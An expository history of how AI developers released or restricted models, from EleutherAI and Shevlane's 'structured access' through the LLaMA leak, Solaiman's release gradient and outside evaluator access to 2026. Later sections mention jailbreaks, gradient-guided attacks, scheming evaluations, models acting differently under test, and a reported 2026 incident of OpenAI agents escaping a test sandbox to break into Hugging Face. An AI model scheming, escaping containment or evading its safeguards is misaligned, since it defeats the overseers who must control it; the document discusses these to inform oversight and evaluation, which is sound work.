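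EleutherAI tried to solve these problems by building an open equivalent of GPT-3. Connor Leahy, the student who had decided in 2019 not to release his own version of GPT-2, founded it in July 2020 with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. The group did not have OpenAI's training data, so it collected and published the Pile, an 825-gibibyte dataset of text from 22 sources. In 2021 it released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and then GPT-J, with 6 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, followed in early 2022.

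Leahy thought that the falling price of convincing text was part of a trend that EleutherAI's decision would not change. But he said in VentureBeat that the decision could affect whether academics and others without much money could study the technology, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs". EleutherAI also argued that keeping the technology from bad actors was futile, because it expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and well-funded organizations in several countries were already building such models.

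Shevlane and Dafoe had already argued against judging a release only by the most capable attackers, because many others have less talent and computing power. The disagreement with EleutherAI depends on which attackers cause most of the harm. The medical spammers that OpenAI found were probably closer to the middle of the range of talent and computing power, where a free model makes a difference. But if governments cause most of the damage, many small abuses could be consistent with EleutherAI's view.

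Replicating GPT-3 was much harder than replicating GPT-2. The Brown students had replicated GPT-2 in about six months, while EleutherAI needed about a year and a half to reach 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's size. In its account of that period, EleutherAI describes a year of chip shortages, technical trials and debugging. OpenAI's secrecy about its data and methods slowed the group somewhat, but the price and scarcity of computing power were probably greater obstacles.

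Unlike GPT-3 customers, researchers using EleutherAI's GPT-J could download the model together with the Pile, its training text, and study how that text had affected the model. Others could repeat the work on exactly the same files. But researchers could not check whether the findings also held for a model the size of GPT-3, which was 29 times larger.

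## Structured access set out as a theory, 2022

In January 2022, two months after OpenAI ended the waitlist for GPT-3, Shevlane posted *Structured Access*, a chapter for a handbook on AI governance. He was finishing a doctorate at Oxford on how AI researchers share their work, and GPT-3 was his leading example. OpenAI had worked out its rules as customers came to it, but Shevlane wanted to explain in general terms why such an arrangement can prevent misuse and what a developer has to control for it to work.

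In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a blog post summarizing the paper, he wrote that publishing a model helps researchers and honest users but also people with harmful aims. If a model is kept private, however, outsiders can't check whether it is safe and nobody gets the benefits. Laboratories had kept many of the previous year's most capable models entirely private. Structured access would have meant more access to those models, but less access to models that developers would otherwise have published.

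### A model as information and as a tool

A trained model is information, because it is a file people can copy, inspect and change. It is also a tool that people can use without having the file, much as they use a search engine without seeing its code. Earlier debates about publication norms dealt with models as information, and focused on which parts of a project a laboratory should disclose, such as the paper, the training code, the data or the weights.

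Shevlane doubted that there was a "sweet spot", a selection of a model's parts that would give users enough for good purposes but too little for bad ones. Someone with too few parts to run the model gets nothing from it, while someone with enough can use it for either purpose, because the same ability usually serves both.

His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot model that Microsoft released in November 2019. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes how the model was trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. The researchers filtered out offensive material, but the model still sometimes produced toxic replies. Microsoft therefore published the weights and the training code but held back the decoder, the short program that turns the model's probabilities for the next word into sentences. It also ran an invitation-only demonstration site with toxicity controls.

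Other people soon wrote their own decoders. By 6 January 2020, Microsoft was listing several of them on the page that explained why it would not publish its own. Microsoft's project page also linked to a ten-line decoder from Hugging Face. Anyone who used these decoders had a working chatbot without the toxicity controls.

DialoGPT is an easy case for Shevlane's argument because the missing part was trivial to replace. GPT-2 was harder, and the Brown students needed months to rebuild what OpenAI had withheld. But a part that is harder to replace delays honest users as much as anyone else, so withholding it doesn't create the middle point that Shevlane thought impossible.

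GPT-2's published outputs are a better counterexample, since they helped researchers build detectors but did not help them generate text. Models trained without dangerous material are another. Shevlane's claim is strongest when people have to run the model to benefit from it and its good and bad uses need the same knowledge.

### Use controls, and controls on modification and reproduction

A developer that offers a model as a tool can set rules that it could not enforce if it released the model as a file. Shevlane divided these rules into two groups. The first, use controls, limits who may use the system and what they may do with it. Some use controls are built into the software, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a cap on how much text an account can generate. Others are procedural and applied by people, such as an application form, terms of use or a review before a product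 launches.

Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system or making their own version of it. Keeping the weights on a server is the most important of these. A developer can also approve or refuse requests for fine-tuning, limit how many answers one customer can collect, and forbid customers from training a rival model on those answers.

Use controls fail without the second group because they apply only to the developer's own version of the system. A user who can alter that version can remove the controls, and one who can build another version can ignore them. Microsoft's invitation-only site for DialoGPT had use controls that may have worked well on its visitors, but people could use the model without the site because the weights were available for download.

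Controls on copying also do little on their own to prevent misuse. If a developer protects its model's weights but answers every request, people can misuse the model as easily as before.

Controls on reproduction are also never complete, because users learn something about the model from every answer. Shevlane regarded this as an open research problem and, posting as "ts" on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that funders sponsor work on how easily people can steal a model under different forms of access.

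### Local and cloud deployment

A developer can put both kinds of control into software that runs on the user's own machine. For example, it might sell a program that contains an encrypted model and accepts only certain inputs. But Shevlane thought structured access worked best through the cloud, where the model runs on the developer's servers. The advantage is clearest when a user tries to break the rules.

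Local software has to decrypt the model on the user's machine to run it, so a skilled user may be able to extract the weights. The user can try as many times as necessary without the developer seeing the attempts. If one person succeeds and posts the result, others don't have to repeat the work. Much as with published weights, the developer can fix the weakness only in later copies.

With a cloud service, the filters run on a computer the user doesn't control, and the developer sees failed attempts as well as successful ones. In the blog post, Shevlane presented the developer's power to narrow or withdraw the service as a partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that people learn what a technology does only when it is too late to change it.

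Local software gives honest users, such as hospitals, the same privacy as downloaded weights, but it also hides a fraudster's requests from the developer. Shevlane's preference for the cloud is therefore hardest on people whose work is both legitimate and confidential.

### An example: medical research without diagnosis

Shevlane used medical diagnosis to show how the controls fit together. In the example, a developer has a language model with a good knowledge of the medical literature. The developer wants researchers to use the model for questions about diseases and treatments, but doesn't want anyone to use it to diagnose patients, because it makes mistakes and a patient might act on them.

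First, suppose the developer publishes the weights. It can train the model to decline requests for a diagnosis, and it can forbid diagnosis in the licence. But a start-up that wants to sell cheap diagnoses can download the model and fine-tune it on patient descriptions paired with diagnoses. This takes little fine-tuning, because the model must already link symptoms to diseases to be useful to researchers. The developer won't see the fine-tuning and might not hear of the product. If it does, it can sue for breach of the licence, but it can't take the model back.

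Now suppose the developer keeps the weights and offers an API. Applicants have to say who they are and what they're studying, and the developer checks that they work for a university or hospital. A filter detects requests to diagnose an individual patient. Some users will get around it, perhaps by calling the patient hypothetical. But a customer who describes forty hypothetical patients a day doesn't look like a researcher, and the developer can see this in its records and close the account.

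Some researchers will need more than the standard model. A cancer specialist might want to fine-tune it on trial reports. If the API allowed fine-tuning for any purpose, the start-up could use it to train the model to diagnose, as it did with the downloaded weights. So the developer asks for the training examples and the purpose, approves or refuses the request, and does any approved training on its own servers. The specialist uses the fine-tuned model through the same interface, with the same filter and records.

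This second arrangement is much harder to abuse, but the developer has to make many judgments. A doctor who studies a rare disease may have good reason to ask whether a particular case fits the pattern, which is close to asking for a diagnosis. The developer can use the controls to enforce a line between research and diagnosis, but it still has to decide where to draw that line. If it draws the line cautiously, it blocks some real research. The developer also can't tell from vetting what a customer does with an answer, so an approved doctor could still pass one on to a patient.

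### Who makes the rules

In the example, a private company decides which doctors may ask which questions. That control is the main objection to structured access, and Shevlane took it seriously. A developer that keeps the only copy of an important model can favor some customers, refuse others and change its terms when it likes.

Others have since put the objection more strongly. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai website, argues that whoever has the full model has far more power than people who can only use a restricted service. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, added that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs now have almost no access to the best systems built on them. He blamed the incentives of a few organizations and individuals and did not think anyone had planned this.

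OpenAI's founders had once held a similar view. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, quotes a 2015 interview in which Elon Musk and Sam Altman said they wanted AI to be freely available to everyone. The interviewer asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that if many people had AI systems, there would probably be the occasional bad actor, but that it would be much worse for one system to be far more powerful than the rest, with nothing to counteract it.

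Shevlane replied that the company running the interface could delegate decisions about who gets what access to a trusted, neutral third party. Governments could ban some uses and require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them.

He drew on Wesley Hohfeld, a legal philosopher who distinguished between several things that people call rights. Someone may be free to do something, have a claim that others do it, or have the power to change the rules. By default, a developer with an API is free to refuse a customer and has the power to rewrite the terms. A law could give some customers a claim to be served, or move the power over the terms to a regulator, without changing how the servers work. An API would also be easier to regulate than published weights, because regulators can give orders to its provider.

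This is a good answer to the complaint about who makes the rules, but a weaker one to the complaint on fast.ai's site about who has the model. Even if a regulator sets the terms for customers, the developer's own staff can use the model without those terms unless the regulator also has a say in what happens inside the company. Handing decisions to a government also concentrates power in an institution that many defenders of open models trust no more than they trust OpenAI. The reply was also mostly hypothetical in 2022, because OpenAI made its own decisions about GPT-3 and had little commercial reason to give them up.

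Published weights also spread power less widely than people might think. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI told Shevlane that people constantly complained that they couldn't use even the group's 2.7-billion-parameter model, and that running GPT-3 would take hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. He agreed that an API was "in some ways" more open. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from late 2022, estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the money and skill to run a model like GPT-3. That is far fewer than could use an API, though more than the management of one company, and the number grows as hardware gets cheaper.

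### Doubts about cost and research tools

Readers of the blog post raised more practical problems. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Barker asked what structured access would cost a laboratory compared with publishing the model. She thought that thorough monitoring could take a lot of labor, and that people with forbidden purposes would hide them.

Nobody in the thread had a figure for the cost. Barker noted that OpenAI had evidently been able to afford an API, but OpenAI had customers. A university group can upload a model for almost nothing, with no upkeep, while an API needs servers and staff for as long as people use it. Without help, many small laboratories would still have to choose between publishing their models and withholding them. Shevlane suggested a "GitHub for structured access", a shared service that would host controlled models. This would spread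 the cost, but it would also give whoever ran the service considerable influence over access to everyone's models.

A reply in the forum thread on *Sharing Powerful AI Models* predicted that software would do more of the monitoring as AI improved. It acknowledged that a developer can't always recognize misuse from the requests and answers alone. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports both points, since the company caught hundreds of abusers but could not say how many it had missed.

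Shevlane hoped that outsiders would eventually be able to study a model's internal workings without getting its weights, perhaps by sending code to the developer and receiving only the results, as researchers already do with some private health data. OpenMined, a privacy software community, was working on tools for this, and Twitter had begun a project with it to let outside groups audit its models. But a commenter in the same thread pointed out that good research tools are hard to build, that adapting them for outsiders takes more work, and that laboratories may not want to share them. The commenter asked whether anyone could buy a subscription to the tools that Anthropic, an AI company, used to study its own models.

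A weakness in Shevlane's proposal is that Anthropic had no obvious reason to sell an interface for examining a model's insides. Customers pay for answers, so companies build interfaces that provide them, and few people pay to look inside a model. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Shevlane listed ways to change this, including free software for running structured access programs, early adopters who would set an example, public advocacy, and a conference track for laboratories that share large models in a controlled way. One person liked the conference track but replied that public demands for transparency had so far given companies little incentive. *Model access for third parties*, a 2026 forum post, still listed the inability to fine-tune a model among the gaps between insiders and outsiders, but ranked it below the fact that companies keep their best models to themselves.

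### When another developer publishes an equivalent

*Structured Access* deals mainly with what one developer can control, and less with what happens when another developer publishes a similar model. Shevlane went further into the latter in his thesis, most of which he had written by February 2022. He divided the strategy behind GPT-3 into two parts. First, there must be no freely available equivalent, so that people who want such a model have to go to a developer with controls. Second, that developer must manage access well. *Structured Access* is about the second part, which achieves little without the first.

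The first half doesn't require a monopoly, because several companies can offer similar models as long as they all restrict misuse. A company would undermine the others if it published its weights or sold access without supervision. In early 2022 the companies were behaving much as the strategy required. Cohere and AI21 Labs sold access to their models under rules very like OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that AI21's terms of use linked the company's own name to OpenAI's charter in many places, apparently by mistake.

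Shevlane attributed this period of restraint largely to the "compute moat", the cost of the computing needed to train such a model. One of his interviewees, who had inside knowledge of GPT-3, thought the moat was "tiny" and would last "a year, at best", but it lasted longer. By Rethink Priorities' count, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after the GPT-3 paper but didn't publish its weights. Meta released OPT-175B, which was as good as GPT-3, 23 months after the paper and made the full weights available to researchers on request.

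Models of GPT-3's size were nonetheless becoming easier to train. Rethink Priorities estimated that the computing for the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and about $1.7 million for OPT-175B, largely because chips had improved. A company with enough hardware could also help others train such a model. EleutherAI was close to giving up on a model of GPT-3's size in December 2020, until CoreWeave, which was moving from Bitcoin mining to cloud computing, offered it the use of new chips in return for help testing them.

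Another of Shevlane's interviewees expected the lead held by a few companies and governments to grow once training runs cost billions of dollars. Costs did rise enormously, but the restriction still ends if one of those companies chooses to publish its model, and the paper describes no way for other developers to prevent that.

Structured access may even encourage competitors, because offering a model to thousands of people shows others that such a model is worth building. OpenAI had tried to avoid drawing attention to GPT-3 with a long paper that one interviewee called deliberately dull. Searches for the model peaked in July 2020, almost two months after the paper came out, when early users of the API posted what they had made with it. Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor speeding up the development of similar models. That ranking is one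 researcher's judgement from nine cases, and the GPT-3 paper would have attracted the big laboratories anyway.

However, the controls can remain useful for a while after an equivalent open model is released. Rethink Priorities compared the cost of generating 150 million words with OpenAI's API and with BLOOM, an open model of about GPT-3's size. The API cost about $4,000 and required almost no skill. BLOOM cost about $240 in computing but required roughly three months' work from a very good computer science graduate. A small spammer would probably still choose the API, where OpenAI could catch them, but an organization planning to produce propaganda for years would have good reason to hire someone to run BLOOM.

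## Open releases and the scale between open and closed, 2022–2023

Between April 2022 and March 2023, developers released six prominent AI models on very different terms. BigScience, an international research collaboration, let anyone download BLOOM, a language model the size of GPT-3. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 without saying how large it was. Between these extremes, developers combined applications, licences, delays and hosted services in ways that "open" and "closed" did not describe well.

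### OPT, BLOOM and responsible-use licences

Meta released OPT, a family of language models meant to match GPT-3 in size and performance, in May 2022. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for access to the largest, which had 175 billion. Zhang, Roller and colleagues wrote in *OPT* (2022) that they considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and wanted researchers to measure the model's limitations before companies used it widely.

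The team's own tests supported this caution. OPT-175B was more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text, and the team had left out known remedies because it mainly aimed to replicate GPT-3. Meta's protection against misuse therefore depended mostly on whom it chose to give access. Zhang and colleagues also defended sharing the weights on environmental grounds, since other laboratories would not have to train a similar model. They estimated that developing OPT-175B emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 500 tons for GPT-3.

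The work also shows why scientists wanted access to model weights. Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with GPT-3 at recognizing hate speech, and had to use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. OPT-175B did much better, but they couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the models themselves, because OpenAI might have added safety controls to the API version.

BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022. More than 1,000 researchers had worked on it. *BLOOM* (2022), the project's paper, lists among them Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who replicated GPT-2. According to the model's documentation, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), BLOOM could write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The weights were available to anyone under a Responsible AI License (RAIL).

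A RAIL lets people use and adapt a model but forbids certain uses. The model's owner has to enforce it, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* described as difficult for downloadable models because nobody can fully monitor what users do with them, and lawsuits take time and money. A RAIL probably has the most effect on established companies, which have lawyers and can be sued, and little effect on anonymous spammers.

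These licences also conflict with the usual meaning of open source. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, quotes the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, so a licence that forbids even one harmful use doesn't meet it. Some critics accuse large firms of "open washing" when they advertise openness but meet only part of the definition. The charge fits BLOOM poorly, since BigScience was unusually open about how it built the model. Foster also argues that even partly open models can help other firms learn and cut their costs.

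### Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2

In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. It kept the model on its own servers and gradually admitted people from a waitlist, much as it had with GPT-3. A few months later, the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which also made images from descriptions and could run on a good home computer.

Stability AI planned a staged release, with a hosted version first and the weights later, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version opened. Stability AI then published them under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), with a filter meant to block unsafe images. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the filter mainly blocked sexual images and let through violence and gore. Users who downloaded the model could also disable the filter more easily.

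Stable Diffusion was the first clear case of a freely available model weakening the restrictions on a closed one. The open alternatives to GPT-3 had been much smaller or, like BLOOM, hard to run, so most people who wanted GPT-3's abilities still had to accept OpenAI's rules. People whom DALL-E 2 refused could now use Stable Diffusion, so OpenAI's filters and waitlist restricted only those who still preferred its product. OpenAI opened an API for DALL-E 2 seven months after launching the model, but competition may not have been the reason, since it had also widened access to GPT-3 gradually.

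The loss of control is probably more serious for images than it was for GPT-2's text, because a fake sexual image can hurt its subject after only a few people have seen it, while propaganda needs an audience. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have built deepfake applications on image generators to make such images without consent, and that minors have been among both the users and the victims.

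### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues reported in *LLaMA* (2023) that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and ran on a single graphics processor.

Meta released LLaMA under nearly the same rules as OPT-175B. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said it would approve applicants case by case and allow only noncommercial research, in order to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". On 3 March somebody posted a link to the model's files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Members of Congress later questioned Meta about the leak.

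*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* had warned the month before that limiting a model's downloads to approved people was unreliable, because researchers share files with each other. The risk also grows with the number of people approved. If each of 1,000 approved people independently has a one in a thousand chance of passing the files on, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A developer can cut off an API customer who shares a password, but Meta had no similar way to withdraw the files.

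For advocates of structured access, the lesson was that vetting can't replace control of the weights. In Shevlane's terms, Meta had limited who could use the model without preventing those users from reproducing it. A developer that gives many people the weights should assume that anyone may eventually have them, and ask whether that would be acceptable. The application process probably still had some effect, since the licence gave companies a reason to avoid the leaked copy.

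Meta moved further towards openness. By 2025, as Foster describes, other firms could download Llama models and use them commercially for free, within some limits. The leak gave people who wanted to restrict the most capable models an argument for doing so, but it also showed Meta how much demand there was for a model people could run themselves.

### GPT-4 and the six releases compared

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model's abilities and limitations but not its size, training data, training method or the computing power used. OpenAI had disclosed the number of parameters in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in 2021 the Partnership on AI had advised developers to report their use of computing power. OpenAI cited competition and safety together as its reasons for withholding the details. It said it would share more with outside parties who could advise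 it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

| Model | Who could get what | Terms | What the developer hoped for or feared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Admitted users could make images on OpenAI's servers | OpenAI could withdraw access | OpenAI published a "system card" documenting the model | *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* |
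| OPT-175B, May 2022 | Approved researchers could get the weights | Noncommercial research | Meta hoped for research on limitations before wide commercial use | Zhang and colleagues |
| BLOOM, July 2022 | Anyone could get the weights | RAIL | BigScience hoped for a multilingual model built transparently | *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Anyone could get the weights, after a hosted stage | RAIL | Stability AI's licence and filter addressed misuse | *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* |
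| LLaMA, February 2023 | Approved researchers could get the weights | Noncommercial research | Meta hoped for work on bias and false information, and feared misuse | Meta |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Users could send requests to OpenAI's servers | OpenAI kept the weights and technical details | OpenAI cited competition and safety | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |

### Solaiman's gradient

By 2023, Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, had moved to Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. Her February 2023 paper, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options for releasing a model on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. Hugging Face paid for the research and benefits when developers publish weights, but the paper discusses the dangers of openness at length.

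The first level is a fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use. DeepMind's language model Gopher was an example. The developer has the most control, and outsiders see only what it chooses to show them, which can be misleading. If a company publishes only pictures of animals or human silhouettes, for example, outsiders can't check how its image generator portrays different groups of people. A few wealthy companies also decide how such systems develop, with little influence from the people they affect.

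The second level is staged release, as with GPT-2. Outsiders can study the early versions, but the developer still decides what they get and when. The paper cited Stable Diffusion to argue that developers also need to prevent leaks between stages.

With hosted access, the third level, people use the model through a web page or app, as they did with Midjourney, an image generator on the chat service Discord. Many more people can find faults, including people without technical skills. Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a language model, within three days of its launch, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation. But users can generally only enter a request and see the answer, which limits serious research.

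An API, the fourth level, lets outsiders run large numbers of tests and build products, while the developer keeps the kind of controls OpenAI had over GPT-3. Researchers can sometimes learn things the developer hasn't published. For example, EleutherAI's testing software helped outsiders work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API. Other companies can also benefit, but they depend on the provider.

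At the fifth level, people can download the model and study it closely, but the developer loses the controls it had with an API. Power spreads to everyone with enough hardware and skill, which may still be a small group if the model is large.

A fully open system, the sixth level, also includes the training data, code and documentation. BLOOM and EleutherAI's GPT-J were examples. Outsiders can trace a model's faults to its data and try to rebuild the model, so they depend least on the original developer. People with harmful aims get the same materials, and the developer cannot restrict access.

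Solaiman treated vetting users as a choice separate from the form of access. A developer can restrict a hosted model, an API or a download to approved people, or open any of them to the public. Vetting makes misuse harder, but the developer still decides who deserves access, so it can concentrate power even when approved people get the weights.

The scale is more useful for describing a release than for deciding on one. It combines timing, the form of access and the amount of disclosure, and a model can be open in one respect and closed in another. OpenAI made GPT-4 available to many users but published almost no technical details about it. A model can also become more open without the developer's agreement, as LLaMA did when its weights leaked.

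Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while larger ones, especially those from big companies, tended to be closed. She thought the risks of powerful models might explain this, but the companies also had strong commercial reasons to keep them closed.

### From release to practical access

Two years later, Solaiman and colleagues argued that this debate had focused too much on what developers make available. People may be unable to use a model even when they are free to download it, and preventing downloads may still leave a model easy to misuse. *Beyond Release* therefore examined three conditions for using a system: whether people can afford to run it (resourcing), whether they have the skill and tools to use it (technical usability), and whether it is useful to them, for example in their own language (utility).

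Open-weight models can be expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, at its original numerical precision would require about $300,000 worth of graphics processors, not including servers, electricity or staff. The same money would have bought 20 billion tokens of output, or roughly 15 billion words, from the closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $15 per million tokens.

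Most users would therefore rent Llama from a company that had the hardware, at a similar price per token. That company could monitor its customers and cut them off, just as the developer of a closed model can. Only people who ran the weights themselves would avoid these controls, and few could afford to run a model this large.

Closing a model doesn't always limit misuse to a small group. People need no technical skill to use a chat window, and some planning attacks have used popular chatbots for advice. Developers of closed models can also weaken their own safeguards by selling fine-tuning, which may undo a model's safety training even when the customer doesn't intend it. Solaiman and colleagues add that a developer with more users has more to monitor, often in languages for which it has fewer resources.

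The argument is a useful correction to claims that publishing weights immediately puts a capability in everyone's hands. But *Beyond Release* lists benefits and risks without saying how to weigh them. High running cost is also a weak reason to think a dangerous model safe to publish, because a developer can't assume the model will stay expensive to run. Less than three years after GPT-3 came out, LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single processor and got better results. By 2024, Microsoft's phi-3-mini could run on a phone and had benchmark results comparable to those of OpenAI's later GPT-3.5.

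## Access for outside researchers and evaluators, 2019–2026

Advocates of structured access such as Shevlane hoped that outsiders could keep studying models whose weights they did not have. OpenAI had tried something similar on a small scale with GPT-2's research partners. But developers built their APIs for customers, who need much less from a model than scientists or auditors do.

### What an ordinary API leaves out

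Some research requires only sending text to a model and reading its replies. For example, a team studying a model's medical answers can ask it ten thousand questions and count the wrong answers.

To repeat an experiment on a model, researchers need access to the same model. In March 2023 OpenAI announced, with only a few days' notice, that it would shut off Codex, its code-writing model. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted about a hundred papers that had used it. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept Codex available to them through its researcher access program. Researchers could not have kept the model available themselves, though it was easy for OpenAI to do so.

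To explain why a model behaves as it does, researchers usually need its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a request and answering. An ordinary API doesn't provide them. Researchers who have access to activations can look for a pattern that appears when the model says something false, then change those numbers and see whether the answer changes.

Fine-tuning helps a tester find out the worst a model could do. A model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may be unable to explain it, or may be able to but trained to refuse. Retraining it on examples of compliance can show which is true. Some companies sell fine-tuning, but they screen the training examples, and a tester who wants to remove the safety training looks much like someone planning to misuse the model.

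Some claims can only be checked against the training data. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior. If a model does well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down, outsiders need the training data and evaluation logs to tell whether the company trained the model to pass that test.

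### How much access is enough?

In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to match kinds of research to the kinds of access they need. They counted the kinds of access used in published safety studies and interviewed researchers about their needs. Their taxonomy distinguishes sampling (getting answers from a model), fine-tuning (training it further), inspecting (looking at its internal workings) and modifying (changing those workings directly). They found that poor access often held research back, but that needs varied greatly between fields. For example, a study of political bias may need only sampling, while a study of how a model stores facts requires inspecting the model and probably modifying it.

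Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs". These would tell researchers which model they were using and keep old versions running. They would show the model's probabilities for each word, allow more kinds of fine-tuning, and offer families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

These recommendations followed the principle of "minimal sufficient access", under which researchers get only the access their study requires, so that dangerous capabilities spread as little as possible. This works well when researchers know in advance what they need. Auditors looking for unknown faults often don't, because one odd result determines what they need to examine next. If the developer fixes their access beforehand, it also limits which faults they can find.

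In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send requests and read answers. White-box access adds the model's weights, activations and gradients. Gradients show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. An auditor can use them to calculate which edits to a prompt move the model closer to a forbidden answer, and repeat the calculation until the model gives one. Without gradients, the auditor has to search by trial and error. Casper and colleagues also called for "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and results of the company's own tests.

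Black-box testing can still find many faults, and people regularly jailbreak models using only a text box. But when a black-box auditor finds nothing, the model may be safe or the auditor may have tried the wrong prompts. So deeper access matters most when a company wants to use the audit as evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues therefore argued that auditors should always report what access they had.

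One objection to white-box access is that the weights might leak, as LLaMA's did after Meta sent out the files. Casper and colleagues suggested ways to give auditors this access without sending them the weights. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, run their analyses through a restricted interface, and accept legal penalties for leaks.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Companies' terms of service forbade users from getting harmful material out of a model, but researchers can't test safeguards without trying to do so. Some researchers feared that they would lose their accounts or face a lawsuit.

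The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because the company often can't tell a researcher from an abuser by their requests. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, or that companies could offer a proper appeal. A safe harbor doesn't give researchers activations or training data, but they don't have to persuade the company that their project is worthwhile, as they would in its own access program.

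### What the schemes gave

OpenAI's researcher access program mainly gave approved applicants up to $1,000 in API credits, which helps students who can't afford large numbers of requests. But apart from cases like Codex, researchers got the same kind of access as paying customers. In 2026, OpenAI added a fellowship that, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), funds outside researchers to do independent safety work from September 2026 to February 2027.

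The National Deep Inference Fabric, funded by the US National Science Foundation and led by Northeastern University, gives much deeper access. It runs large models on shared hardware. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or change, sends it to the service and gets the results back. This is close to the arrangement Shevlane hoped for, and it spares universities the cost of running models like Llama 3.1 405B themselves.

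But the Fabric runs open-weight models, so the remote access that Shevlane wanted for closed models is now available for models that anyone can already download. Researchers can learn a lot from these, but they can't be sure that a finding also holds for a closed model that a company trained differently.

*Model access for third parties* points out that when companies keep their best models to themselves, outsiders also lose the work those models could do for them. If AI systems do a growing share of research, an outside safety group with only last year's model will fall behind. The post estimated the value of the AI labor at stake in billions of dollars.

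Governments had more bargaining power than universities. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States followed with its own. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* mentions both institutes, along with Apollo Research and METR, two independent groups that test models. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend, and METR tested how well o1 worked on its own.

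The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published their results in November. The US institute reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards it tested in most cases. Anthropic could learn of the problem before launch, but the public learned of it about a month afterwards. The tests were voluntary, and the institutes had limited time and no power to stop the release.

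### From testing finished models to working inside the company

By 2026 some evaluators thought that testing a model just before release was too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that companies use new models internally long before selling them, and that a model could do serious damage there, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. It added that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

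The argument gained force after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Apollo argued that testing the finished model could not have caught this, since the incident happened much earlier in development. TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers believe permanent outside observers could have prevented it, a plausible claim that nobody can test.

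Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the investigation afterwards, in which two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit got two days at OpenAI, and six in total after two more invitations. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More time would have helped, but people working at human speed may struggle to review the output of a thousand agents however long they stay.

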